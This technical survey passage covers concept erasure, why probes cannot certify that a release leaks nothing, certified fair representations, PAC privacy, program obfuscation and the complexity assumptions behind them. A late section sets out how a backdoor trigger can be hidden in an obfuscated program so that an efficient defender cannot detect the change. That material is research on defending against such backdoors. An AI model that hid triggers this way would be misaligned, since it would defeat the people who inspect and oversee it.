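The advantage was smaller on tweets. For mentions, the conditional autoencoder only matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels. It was also faster, taking about 9 minutes for a full run of 500 passes over the BERT biographies, compared with 25 minutes for 15 rounds of Obliviator without task labels.

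Both methods use the same penalty against gender, so these results suggest that much of Obliviator's loss came from how it preserved information rather than from hiding gender. However, the evidence comes from the developers of the better-performing method, and neither method had reached exact independence at these settings.

### Guarantees and costs side by side

The losses in performance on the permitted task below are not strictly comparable. The figure for LEACE comes from He and colleagues' work on chest X-rays, where the permitted task was detecting a collapsed lung, and the others come from BERT embeddings of biographies. Saillenfest and Lemberger also used weaker classifiers to look for gender than Akbari and colleagues or Simai and colleagues did, so density matching probably looks better at hiding gender than it is.

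| Method | Readers it can stop | Where the guarantee holds | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Linear readers trained with a convex loss | Exactly on the fitting sample, approximately on new people | Linear readers' AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731 |
| Kernel erasure | Readers that are linear in the chosen feature space | On the fitting sample, as far as the approximation and training succeed | Gender accuracy stayed at least 8 points above chance |
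| Density matching | Every reader, if the groups' distributions match exactly | In the population if the true distance is zero, which training does not ensure | Profession fell from 80% to 66%, with gender at 56% |
| Obliviator | Every reader, if the true HSIC is zero | In the population under that condition, which training does not ensure | Profession fell from about 80% to 56–61%, with gender at 56% |
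| Conditional autoencoder | Every reader, if the true HSIC is zero | Same condition as Obliviator, plus a proof that nothing more could be kept if reconstruction is exact | Profession fell from about 80% to 74%, with gender at 56% |

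## Can testing show that nothing leaks?

Most of the evidence that a nonlinear eraser hides a property is that probes (classifiers trained to predict the property from the eraser's output) did badly. One accurate probe is enough to prove that the output leaks, but poor results can't prove that it doesn't, because a probe's performance is only a lower limit on what the best reader could achieve.

### Probes that failed while the property leaked

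An early warning came from text classifiers. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small neural network to turn tweets into vectors for tasks such as predicting sentiment. As in Zhao and Gordon's census experiment, they penalized it whenever a second network, the adversary, recovered a protected attribute, here the author's race, gender or age. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance on their balanced data.

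They then froze the vectors and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It recovered race with 56.0% accuracy in the sentiment task and 63.1% in another task, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%. When they repeated the sentiment test on tweets not used in training, accuracy on race rose to 59.7%. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all reduced the leakage, but none eliminated it. The new classifier probably did better than the adversary because it trained on fixed vectors, while the adversary trained against a network that changed at every step.

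A different kind of probe can recover far more than the adversary used in training. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, attacked three published adversarial methods on census records. Against one of them, the kind of adversary used in training recovered the protected attribute with 50.0% accuracy. An attacker that first applied simple preprocessing to the vectors reached 85.2%.

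Akbari and colleagues found a similar case in the single four-layer network that they compared with Obliviator's repeated rounds. Neural probes with two hidden layers performed at chance on the network's output, but a support vector machine classifier with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80% on the same representation. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural probes, the probes matched the support vector machine. The original representation therefore still contained the information, and the neural probes had missed it because they were hard to train.

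Other tests are guaranteed to pass even if information remains. After LEACE, a logistic regression trained and scored on the data used to fit LEACE must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because its best fit is a constant. He et al. got this result for all 85 pairs of CelebA features. But small neural networks tested on new people had average AUROCs between 0.863 and 0.903 on the same embeddings.

Even training several probes and keeping the best one can understate the leak. For the chest X-rays, He et al. trained a linear and a neural attacker and kept whichever did better on a small validation set. With embeddings from the medical network BiomedCLIP, the chosen attackers scored 0.648 among patients with the same diagnosis, while the neural attacker alone scored 0.731.

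Akbari and colleagues propose the stricter check of whether a flexible classifier can fit even its own training examples. After they applied Obliviator, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell to near chance. This is better evidence than low accuracy on new examples. But as they acknowledge, a sufficiently flexible classifier can memorize any finite set of distinct points, so the tester has to decide how much flexibility is reasonable.

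### A leak that a million samples would miss

A better probe would have caught each of these leaks. For some leaks, no test on a realistic number of samples would work.

Let Z be uniformly distributed over 2⁶⁴ values, and let A be a fixed random function of Z, made by tossing a fair coin once for each value and recording the results. A reader who knows the function recovers A from Z without error. Z is only 64 bits, which is small for a release, since four 16-bit numbers hold that many and a BERT embedding has 768 numbers.

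A tester receives a million samples of Z with their true values of A. These form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of sharing the same Z, so the chance of any repeat is about 3 in 100 million. Without a repeat, each value of A comes from a separate coin toss, just as it would if A had nothing to do with Z.

Any test, whether it trains a neural network or computes HSIC, is therefore almost equally likely to pass this release and one that hides the property perfectly. Averaged over the possible functions, the two probabilities differ by at most 3 in 100 million. A test that passes 95% of perfectly hiding releases also passes about 95% of these, so testing samples alone can't show that a release hides a property from every reader.

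Enough data would expose this particular leak. With about 19 billion samples, the tester could expect ten pairs of samples with the same release, and the two values of A would agree in each pair. For a release of 128 bits, expecting ten such pairs would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ samples.

### Can readers do better than the tester?

One reply is that readers have to learn from samples too. A reader with the same million examples and no other knowledge knows A only for the values in the file. The probability that the next person's value is among them is about 5 in 100 trillion, so this reader is also at chance. No one could store the random function either, because it takes up more than two billion gigabytes. If every reader has to learn A from labeled examples, a leak that no learner can find does no harm.

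This is a good reply when the tester and the reader have the same data and knowledge, but often they don't. The reader may get more data later, or may know how the holder made the release. A function that looks random can also have a short description, as a cipher with a 128-bit key does, and a reader who has the key needs no examples.

Two readers with identical data can also differ in how much they learn. Akbari and colleagues' neural probes and support vector machine had the same examples, yet one kind was at chance and the other at 80%. What a learner gets out of its examples depends on the assumptions built into it, and a later reader may bring better ones, for instance from a model pretrained on other data. A failed test is therefore evidence about readers whose assumptions are no better than the tester's. (Measures of usable information make this explicit by naming the class of readers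 in advance.)

Ordinary embeddings probably don't hide gender in anything as irregular as a random function. That assumption is less safe for the output of an eraser trained against a particular probe, because training rewards the eraser equally for removing the information and for putting it in a form the probe can't learn to detect.

### Bounds on mutual information

Estimating I(Z;A) has the same problem. Suppose a procedure takes a million samples and outputs an upper bound on I(Z;A) that is correct with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. For the random function, I(Z;A) is essentially 1 bit, so the procedure must output at least that much 99% of the time. A million samples can't distinguish this case from independence, so the procedure must output at least that much almost as often when nothing leaks. Such a bound is uninformative because a yes-or-no property can't leak more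 than 1 bit anyway.

A better-known result concerns bounds in the other direction. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider procedures that output a lower bound on mutual information, again correct with 99% probability for every distribution. They prove that with N samples, where N is at least 50, the output is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

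with probability at least 96%. For a million samples this is about 33 nats, or 47 bits.

The proof also relies on the rarity of repeats. The true distribution may have vastly more than N² values. McAllester and Stratos replace its rare values with on the order of N² equally likely ones, enough that N samples probably contain none of them twice. The samples then look the same under both distributions, but the replacement's entropy is only about 2 ln N nats plus a constant. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a lower bound valid for the replacement has to stay below that figure. They also found an error in an earlier theorem that neural networks can give accurate estimates from a moderate number of samples.

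The limit doesn't prevent anyone from proving that gender leaks, since that requires certifying at most 1 bit. It does matter for showing that a release is still useful, because with ten thousand biographies nobody can certify that the release keeps more than about 34 bits of the original embedding, even if it keeps hundreds. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* cites McAllester and Stratos as a reason not to optimize mutual information directly.

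A certificate of hiding is possible if the holder restricts the form of the release or makes an assumption about the data.

### Few enough outputs to count

The simplest restriction is to allow only a small number of release values, so that each one appears many times in a sample. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree that sorts people into k cells and releases the same vector for everyone in a cell. It builds the tree with splits that make each cell informative about the task but keep it as evenly mixed as possible in the hidden property. In a six-cell tree built on US census data, one cell contained everyone over 24 who had at least a bachelor's degree and worked in management, business or science.

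A reader of such a release can do no better than pick the likelier group in each cell. The best possible balanced accuracy, meaning the average of the accuracies on the two groups, is

½ Σ max[P(z|A=0), P(z|A=1)],

where the sum runs over the k cells. The holder estimates each part of this from samples and adds a margin for error. Exact binomial confidence intervals cover the overall shares of the two groups and the mix within each cell, and Hoeffding's inequality covers how common each cell is. The three error probabilities add up to 5%. If S is the resulting upper limit on balanced accuracy, then the gap between the groups in how often any reader predicts "yes" is at most T = 2S − 1.

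The certificate needs no assumption about the distribution or the reader, except that the samples come independently from the population the holder cares about. The holder must also fix the tree before looking at the samples used to test its cells. To cover readers with side information W, the holder would have to repeat the calculation for each value of W.

For a fixed number of people, using more cells raises the ceiling that testing can put on a reader's accuracy. Suppose 10,000 people fall evenly into 10 cells and each cell's sample splits exactly 50/50. The margin for the mix within cells alone then puts the ceiling at about 55%. With 100 cells of 100 people each, the ceiling is about 68%, even though the samples show no sign of a leak.

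Jovanović and colleagues tested their method on a health dataset with age as the hidden property. One of their releases allowed 79.3% accuracy on the task. An ordinary classifier had a gap of 26.2% on this release, and the certified maximum was 39.1%, which caps balanced accuracy on age at 70%. They trained 24 other classifiers on the same release, half of them designed to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the certified maximum.

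FARE's best accuracy was at most 1.5 points below that of classifiers using the original data. It lost more accuracy on tasks the tree was not designed for. In one of five such tests, accuracy was 67.4% with a certified gap of 0.48 and 63.0% with a certified gap of 0.12. Fair Normalizing Flows reached 73.0% on that task at the looser setting.

A successor, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), lets the holder choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level before training. Its guarantee is meant to cover every later task and model, but the main method relies on training an optimal adversary. For the random function, no adversary trained on a million samples would come close to optimal. According to the paper, known upper bounds on the gap could replace the adversary, which would be safer if the holder can compute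 them.

### Encoders with known densities

Balunović and colleagues keep continuous releases and instead assume that the holder knows how the source is distributed in each group. An ordinary neural network can map many inputs to the same output, which makes the output's distribution intractable. They use normalizing flows, which are invertible networks whose stretching of space is easy to compute. If f is the flow for group a and x = f⁻¹(z), then

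p(z|a) = p(x|a) · |det ∂x/∂z|.

The best reader compares the two groups' densities at the release z and guesses the group with the higher one. If the property is evenly split, this reader's accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the total variation distance between the two groups' releases. Training brings the two distributions closer together, and the holder then computes Δ by drawing points from both.

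Each group has its own flow, so the holder must look up A for every person in the release, which the rule A → X → Z forbids. This lets the method do things that a single transformation can't. A reader who knows both flows can invert them, but gets two candidate originals, one from each group, which are about equally probable if training has worked.

On census records, the computed ceiling on attack accuracy was 61.1%, and the best attack that Balunović and colleagues tried reached 59.6%. Task accuracy was 84.4%, compared with about 86% for the adversarial methods. On crime data, where the task and the property are closely linked, reducing Δ from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered task accuracy from 85% to 69%.

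These ceilings hold for the estimated densities, so any error in the estimates weakens the guarantee, as it does with perfect erasure functions. Balunović and colleagues concede that the size of the error is often too hard to calculate. For the random function, a tester would estimate the same uniform distribution for both groups and compute a Δ of 0, although the true Δ is 1.

Jovanović and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the flows, object that guaranteed density estimates require restrictive assumptions, such as smoothness. The method therefore best suits tables with few columns, or cases where a trusted body supplies the densities.

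### Noise calibrated by simulation

Adding noise is another way around this problem, because it blurs the fine detail that could carry a leak. Enough noise added to the 64-bit value would mix each value with so many neighbors that their coin tosses average out. The holder then needs to know only how widely the release varies, which is much easier to estimate than its whole distribution.

Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, turn this into a guarantee against readers with unlimited computing power who know both the distribution of the data and the procedure behind the release. The holder chooses what counts as a successful guess, such as recovering a record to within a certain error. If p₀ is the best chance of success before the release and p the best chance after it, then

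D(p‖p₀) ≤ I(Z;X),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins with these probabilities. The same limit on I(Z;X) covers every definition of success at once. With a budget of 0.01 nats, a 50% chance can rise to at most 57%, and a 1% chance to at most 2.7%.

To meet a budget B, the holder simulates the release many times on data from the assumed distribution and measures its variance, s². Gaussian noise with variance σ² then limits the information to

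I(Z;X) ≤ ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) ≤ s²/(2σ²),

because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. Setting the right-hand side equal to B gives σ² = s²/(2B), the rule in *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026), which applies the method to database queries. At B = 0.01, the noise is about seven times as wide as the natural spread of the release.

In the village where either all 100 people carry an infection or none does, the count has a standard deviation of 50 if both cases are equally likely. The rule therefore adds noise of about 354, and a reader of the noisy count is right only 56% of the time. Differential privacy at ε = 0.1 added noise of 14, and the reader was right 99.7% of the time.

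The improvement depends on assuming the right distribution. A holder who thought each villager had an independent 50% chance of infection would simulate a standard deviation of 5 and add noise of 35. The reader would then be right 92% of the time.

In one version of PAC Privacy, the data holder creates the uncertainty and so knows the distribution exactly. For example, the holder might choose a study's participants at random from a pool of patient records. A reader may know the whole pool, and the secret is which records were chosen. This hides who took part, but not facts about the pool. Hiding everything about X would also limit what readers can learn about the permitted task to the same B, so the company with the biographies couldn't use this approach to release embeddings that still reveal professions.

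Xiao and Devadas claim that the noise PAC Privacy adds need not grow with the size of the release. In the worst case, differential privacy needs noise whose total length grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. PAC Privacy can add little noise in directions where the output barely varies.

Two 2026 papers extend the method to machine learning. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* adds noise to a model's predictions, and *PACZero* adds it while fine-tuning a language model. The variance formula adds more noise than necessary unless the output is Gaussian before the noise is added. *PACZero* improves the calibration by releasing a single plus or minus sign at a time, which lets it calculate the mutual information exactly. The reduction in noise is negligible at a budget of 0.01 nats but grows with the budget.

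Leakage is harder to bound over repeated releases. According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which applies the method to text generation, earlier results on combining releases had one of three drawbacks: the holder had to fix all the questions in advance, the holder had to draw a new secret at every step, or the bound on total leakage grew with the square of the number of steps. With that quadratic growth, a hundred words at 0.0001 nats each would give a bound of 1 nat instead of 0.01. An even-odds property contains only 0.69 nats, so a bound of 1 nat guarantees nothing about it.

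## Do limits on the reader's computing power change the answer?

Independence hides a property even from readers with unlimited time, whereas encryption relies on readers having limited time. Suppose a hospital stores each patient's record in a 10,000-bit file. Most of the file is fixed formatting, so the record A has only 1,000 bits of entropy. The hospital encrypts the file with a random 128-bit key and publishes the ciphertext Z.

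Shannon's perfect secrecy would require a key of at least 1,000 bits. With a shorter key, a reader with unlimited time can decrypt Z under every possible key. A wrong key produces what looks like 10,000 random bits, and only about one such file in 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ has the format of a patient record, so the true key is almost certainly the only one that yields a valid record. The ciphertext therefore determines the record, and I(Z;A) is 1,000 bits, the same as if the hospital had published the file unencrypted.

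A computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Cryptographers require only that no efficient reader do noticeably better with the ciphertext than without it. A reader is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key. Nobody has proved that any cipher with a short key meets this standard, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP.

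### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that does distinguish the encrypted file from the plain one. They fix a class V of allowed readers and set

I_V(Z→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z).

H_V(A|Z) is the lowest average log loss that any reader in V achieves with the release, and H_V(A) is the lowest without it. If V contains every reader, the difference H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only logistic regressions, the difference is zero for every linearly guarded release, such as the two circles of women's and men's points.

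Processing can increase usable information, though it can never increase mutual information. Replacing each point on the circles with its squared distance from the center raises the usable information for logistic regressions from 0 to 1 bit. Decrypting the hospital's file raises the usable information for efficient readers from almost zero to 1,000 bits.

If the readers in V can do the processing themselves, it cannot increase the information they can extract from Z, because a reader that processes Z and then guesses is already in V. Decryption can increase it because it requires either the key, which is side information, or more time than the readers in V have.

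Usable information is also easier to measure. Xu and colleagues prove that a sample gives a reliable estimate when V is simple enough. But such an estimate can miss information that the release contains, as with the random function of a 64-bit release, which no test on a million samples could detect. There are so many more functions on 64 bits than programs under 137 gigabytes that, almost certainly, no such program predicts this function's value more than 50.02% of the time, however long it runs. The usable information for all these programs is close to zero, while the mutual information is 1 bit.

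### Why encryption seldom helps a public release

A key doesn't help the company with the biographies here, just as it doesn't in Shannon's setting, because the firms that predict professions would need the key too. The company could publish professions openly and encrypt the rest, but the encrypted part would be useless to anyone without the key, so the company might as well leave it out.

Limits on the reader's computing power also don't reduce the accuracy lost on a task when hiding a property linked to it. In the clinic of nurses and doctors, a reader can turn a prediction of profession into a guess at gender in a single step, so Zhao and Gordon's bound applies even to readers with very little computing power.

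A more ambitious approach encodes training data so that a learning algorithm can use it but nobody can read it. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2021) study schemes that alter each training example before passing it to an ordinary learner. They prove that no such scheme can be both generally useful and private in the strong sense that a reader cannot tell which of two datasets the holder encoded.

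Hiding the property is difficult because a reader can run the learner too. Suppose one dataset labels X-rays by whether they show a collapsed lung, and another labels the same X-rays by whether they show a chest tube. If the encoded data are good enough to train an accurate model, a reader can train one, test it on a few X-rays whose answers are known, and see which dataset was encoded.

This argument does not rule out an encoding that meets the weaker goal of protecting individual images. Carlini and colleagues attacked one such proposal, InstaHide, which blends each private image with several others and then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. Taking absolute values removes the effect of the flips. They trained a neural network to recognize which encodings shared a private image, grouped the encodings accordingly, and solved for the original pixels. They recovered recognizable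 versions of all 100 private images used in a public challenge of 5,000 encodings.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on ciphertexts, lets a learner train on data it can't read. But the resulting model is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read its answers.

### Programs as releases

A holder who wants readers to have only the answers to a task can usually publish the answers. That doesn't work when readers will want answers about inputs that don't exist yet, like next year's biographies. The holder then has to release a program, such as a trained language model, and its code may reveal more than its answers do.

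Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, defined the ideal form of protection. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger and slower. It is a virtual black box if, for every efficient reader R, there is an efficient simulator S that never sees any code and satisfies

|P(R outputs 1, given O(P)) − P(S outputs 1, given only queries to P)| ≤ a negligible amount.

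The simulator can submit inputs to P and see the answers. So if a reader can extract a yes-or-no fact from the obfuscated code, someone using the program over the internet could extract it too.

### The proof of Barak and colleagues

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves this for all programs. Their proof starts with two random 128-bit strings, α and β, and two programs. The first, C, returns β when its input is α and returns 0 otherwise. The second, D, takes a program's code as input, runs it on α for a limited number of steps, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

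Let the hidden property A be a coin toss. On heads, the holder obfuscates C and D. On tails, the holder obfuscates D and a dummy program that returns 0 on every input.

A reader who has both obfuscated programs can run the obfuscated D on the other one. Obfuscation doesn't change what a program computes, so the result is 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The reader learns A with certainty in one short computation.

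Someone with only query access will almost certainly see the same answers either way. A query to the first program helps only if it is exactly α, which has a chance of 1 in 2¹²⁸. A query to D has to be the code of some program, and D returns 1 only if that program outputs β on α, which is just as unlikely. After a trillion queries, the chance of having learned anything is still below 1 in 10²⁶.

So far the holder has released two programs. Barak and colleagues combine them into one by adding an input bit that selects which to run. The reader makes two copies of the obfuscated program, fixes the bit differently in each, and runs one copy on the code of the other.

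Circuits accept inputs of a fixed length, so the obfuscated program may be too long to serve as its own input. Barak and colleagues solve this problem by adding functions that let the reader run the program one logic gate at a time on encrypted bits. One function returns α in encrypted form. Another takes two encrypted bits and the name of a gate, and returns the encrypted result. The last checks whether a list of encrypted bits decrypts to β.

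The theorem doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard, even though this version needs secure encryption. An efficient virtual-black-box obfuscator would itself provide what is needed to build such encryption, so assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction.

The theorem depends on the simulator being efficient, because with 2¹²⁸ queries it could find α and learn everything the code reveals. An efficient reader of the code can learn something that a user of the program could learn only with an infeasible number of queries. The programs are contrived, like the side information in Dwork and Naor's proof, but one contrived family is enough to rule out a general method.

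### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs have the same length and compute the same function, no efficient reader can tell which one the holder obfuscated. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik (2026) describes this as hiding the code rather than the data.

A holder with unlimited computing time could easily achieve this, even against readers with unlimited computing power. The holder would search all programs up to a given length in alphabetical order and release the first one that computes the same function as the original code. The released program depends only on that function, so by the data processing inequality no reader can learn anything about the original code beyond the function.

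An efficient obfuscator almost certainly can't hide code from readers with unlimited computing power. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) shows that such an obfuscator would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of problem classes above NP that most complexity theorists believe to be infinite. If a logical formula has no solution, it computes the same function as the formula "false", so the obfuscations of the two would have nearly identical distributions. If it has a solution, the two formulas compute different functions, so their obfuscations would never coincide. Known protocols could use this difference to give short interactive proofs that a formula has no solution, and experts believe such proofs can't exist for that problem in general.

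Goldwasser and Rothblum also explain why the weaker goal is worth having. They call an obfuscator best-possible if anything an efficient reader learns from O(P), an efficient algorithm could also learn from any other program P′ of the same length that computes the same function. An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator has this property because anyone given P′ can compute O(P′) and run the reader on it, and the reader's output will look the same as on O(P). So if any way of writing the program hides a secret, the obfuscated version hides it too, provided the programs are padded to the same length.

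### Behavior and code

Suppose the company releases a program that predicts professions. Obfuscation can't hide whether the program makes more mistakes about women than about men, because a user can measure that from its answers. It can hide which of two equivalent algorithms the program uses, or a name that a programmer left in a comment.

A program's behavior may depend on a secret trigger that nobody would find by trying inputs. Versions with and without the trigger compute different functions, so the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't directly cover them. *On Extractability Obfuscation* (Boyle, Chung and Pass, 2014) shows that this kind of obfuscation can still protect the secret if the two versions differ on only one input.

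Suppose program P₀ has no trigger, and P₁ differs from it only on the input α. For any threshold t, anyone with both programs can write a hybrid that behaves like P₁ on inputs up to t and like P₀ above t. The hybrid is equivalent to P₀ if t is below α and to P₁ otherwise. If some efficient reader could tell the obfuscated P₀ from the obfuscated P₁, anyone with both programs could run that reader on an obfuscated hybrid to learn whether α is above t. A binary search over t would then find a 128-bit α in 128 steps.

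So if α is hard to find even from the code of P₀ and P₁, no efficient reader can detect it in the obfuscated code. The holder can make α hard to find by storing h(α), where h is a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. The program then tests whether h(x) equals h(α). A reader with unlimited time could still find α by trying every input.

### What can and can't be a black box

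Virtual-black-box obfuscation is possible for some kinds of program, including those that can be efficiently reconstructed from queries, because their code reveals nothing that queries don't. For example, 769 queries reveal all of a linear score with 768 weights and a constant.

Programs that almost always return the same answer are at the other extreme. A password checker, for example, can store a one-way hash of the password. *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) covers a much larger class. These programs compute some function of their input and release a message only if the result equals a secret target, which must be unpredictable to someone who knows the function. Security depends on the difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small errors.

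Both C and D from the impossibility proof belong to this class. C compares its input with α, and D runs its input on α and compares the result with β. A holder could obfuscate either alone, but a reader who has one can use it as side information against the other.

*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) extends this problem beyond contrived programs. Its theorem covers every family of programs whose answers look random on more inputs than the program's length could account for, including the pseudorandom functions used throughout cryptography. If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, then for every such family there is side information W that defeats virtual-black-box obfuscation. W depends on the family but not on the particular program the holder releases.

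W is an obfuscated program. It takes the code of any short enough program, runs it on a fixed list of inputs, and uses a secret key to scramble the answers into a single bit. A reader who has the released program can feed it to W and get the bit. Someone with only query access can look up the answers but can't use them, because W accepts only code, and no short program reproduces a long list of random-looking answers. Because the weaker form of obfuscation is possible, the stronger form is therefore impossible for these programs when the reader has side information.

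### Can a defender detect a changed function?

A released program may also conceal something from the people who run it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a yes-or-no function f from a known class and receives a randomly drawn input x*, the trigger. The attacker then chooses a second function f* from the same class that gives the opposite answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives x* and either f or f*, decided by a coin toss, and has to say whether the function is the original.

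Because the trigger is random, learning theory can help the defender. The defender draws m other inputs at random, labels them with the function it received, and uses them to predict the answer on x*. If the prediction differs from the function's actual answer, the defender reports a change.

With probability at least 1 − mε, the attacker hasn't changed the function on any of the m inputs, so the labels are those of the original function. The best predictor is then wrong on a new random input with probability at most d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For d = 100 and ε equal to one in a million, 10,000 examples make both mε and d/m equal to 1%.

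Christiano and colleagues use a more refined voting method to show that an unlimited defender can succeed when ε is much smaller than 1/d. They also show that this is essentially the limit. If ε is 1/d, the attacker can choose d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, start with a random pattern, and flip one answer. The result is another random pattern, so even an unlimited defender can only guess.

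Limiting the defender's computing power can change the answer greatly. The class of programs of up to a million bits that take 128-bit inputs has a VC dimension of at most a million, so a defender with unlimited computing power could use a billion examples to predict the answer on x* with an error of about 0.1%. An efficient defender can also collect a billion examples, but may be unable to find a program that fits them.

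Christiano and colleagues prove that this difficulty exists if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Their attacker starts with an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to compute a pseudorandom bit for each input. The attacker then replaces the key with a version that works on every input except x* and gives no usable information about the correct bit for x*. The attacker also puts the wrong bit for x* in the program.

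The defender can't detect the switch of keys, because a program with the special key and the right bit computes the same function as the original. The defender also can't tell the right bit from the wrong one, because both look random to anyone who has only the special key. The changed function differs from the original on one input in 2¹²⁸, and an efficient defender can't tell the two functions apart any better than by guessing.

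Efficient defense is possible for simpler classes. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the prediction method works unchanged. Defense can also be easier than learning, and Christiano and colleagues give decision trees as an example.

Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and every input is a list of independent fair yes-or-no answers. A random input reaches a leaf more than 16 questions deep less than 1% of the time. If x* were in a leaf at most 16 questions deep in both the original and the changed tree, every input that shared a particular set of at most 32 answers with x* would reach the same two leaves. The trees would disagree on all those inputs, which make up at least one in 4.3 billion of all inputs. An attacker who may change only one input in 10 billion therefore has to put x* more than 16 questions deep in the changed tree. The defender counts the questions and reports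 any input that takes more than 16.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

These results, apart from the theorem of Barak and colleagues, depend on assumptions about which problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted one of the best-known assumptions of this type, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about

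2^(O(n log log n/√log n)),

and the same bound holds for conditions with any fixed number of variables.

The new exponent is compatible with the "subexponential security" that theorems about obfuscation typically assume. That assumption requires only that any attack take at least 2^(n^c) steps for some c above zero, which may be small. The new exponent is smaller than n but larger than n^c for every c below 1. For n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, ignoring constants, it is about 7.5 times smaller than n, whereas n^0.9 is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller.

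Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, therefore propose returning to a hypothesis from 1990. The hypothesis, which remains plausible, is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. They show that many hardness results still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents.

The new algorithm also doesn't speed up ordinary key searches. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extends it to any search whose answers a machine can check in t steps, with t replacing n in the exponent. If checking a 128-bit key takes 10,000 steps, this exponent is over 10,000 (again ignoring constants), compared with 128 for trying every key. Even for 3-SAT itself, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that such algorithms bring no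 gain on general instances with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

### Checking the assumptions one by one

Jain, Lin and Sahai gave the first construction of indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions in 2021. Their 2022 version, which *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (2026) cites, assumes subexponential security for noisy linear equations over a large field, local pseudorandom generators, and the decision linear problem in groups with bilinear maps. Cryptographers already knew an attack on each of these that is asymptotically faster than anything the refutation provides.

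The noisy equations have n unknowns, and a fraction n^(−δ) of the equations are wrong. An attacker can pick n equations at random and solve them, hoping that all of them are right. This works about once in e^(n^(1−δ)) attempts. The running time of a method that writes the problem as 3-SAT with at least n variables has a larger exponent once n is big enough.

A local generator stretches a random seed of n bits into n^(1+τ) bits that should look random, and each output bit depends on only k bits of the seed. The refutation seems most dangerous here because recovering the seed is a satisfiability problem with k variables per condition, but an attacker can distinguish the output from random without recovering the whole seed. Some set of about 2n^(1−τ/(k−1)) seed bits determines at least twice as many output bits. The attacker tries every setting of those seed bits and checks whether any of them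 reproduces the outputs, a test that a truly random string would almost never pass. The number of settings is exponential in n^(1−τ/(k−1)), which grows more slowly than n.

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) replaces the generator with noisy equations that each involve only a few unknowns. The same trick works with a somewhat larger set, so the refutation makes no asymptotic difference there either.

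The decision linear problem becomes easy for anyone who can compute discrete logarithms on the elliptic curve behind the bilinear map. Soon after the refutation, researchers in Bochum used it to compute discrete logarithms on curves over b-bit prime fields in time 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))), as kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. Previously, the best general methods for ordinary curves took exponential time. Curves with efficient bilinear maps were already weaker, because the map turns the problem into one about finite fields, where the exponent in the best methods' running time grows roughly like the cube root of the field's length in bits. Obfuscation constructions therefore already had to allow for a faster attack.

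The 2022 construction no longer needs LWE, but the obfuscation of compute-and-compare programs relies on it. A month before the refutation, Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, solved some versions of LWE in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)), an exponent that also grows faster than n^c for every c below 1. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive an attack from the refutation's method on versions with extra algebraic structure. According to the derivation, this attack would outperform older ones only at astronomical sizes, if at all.

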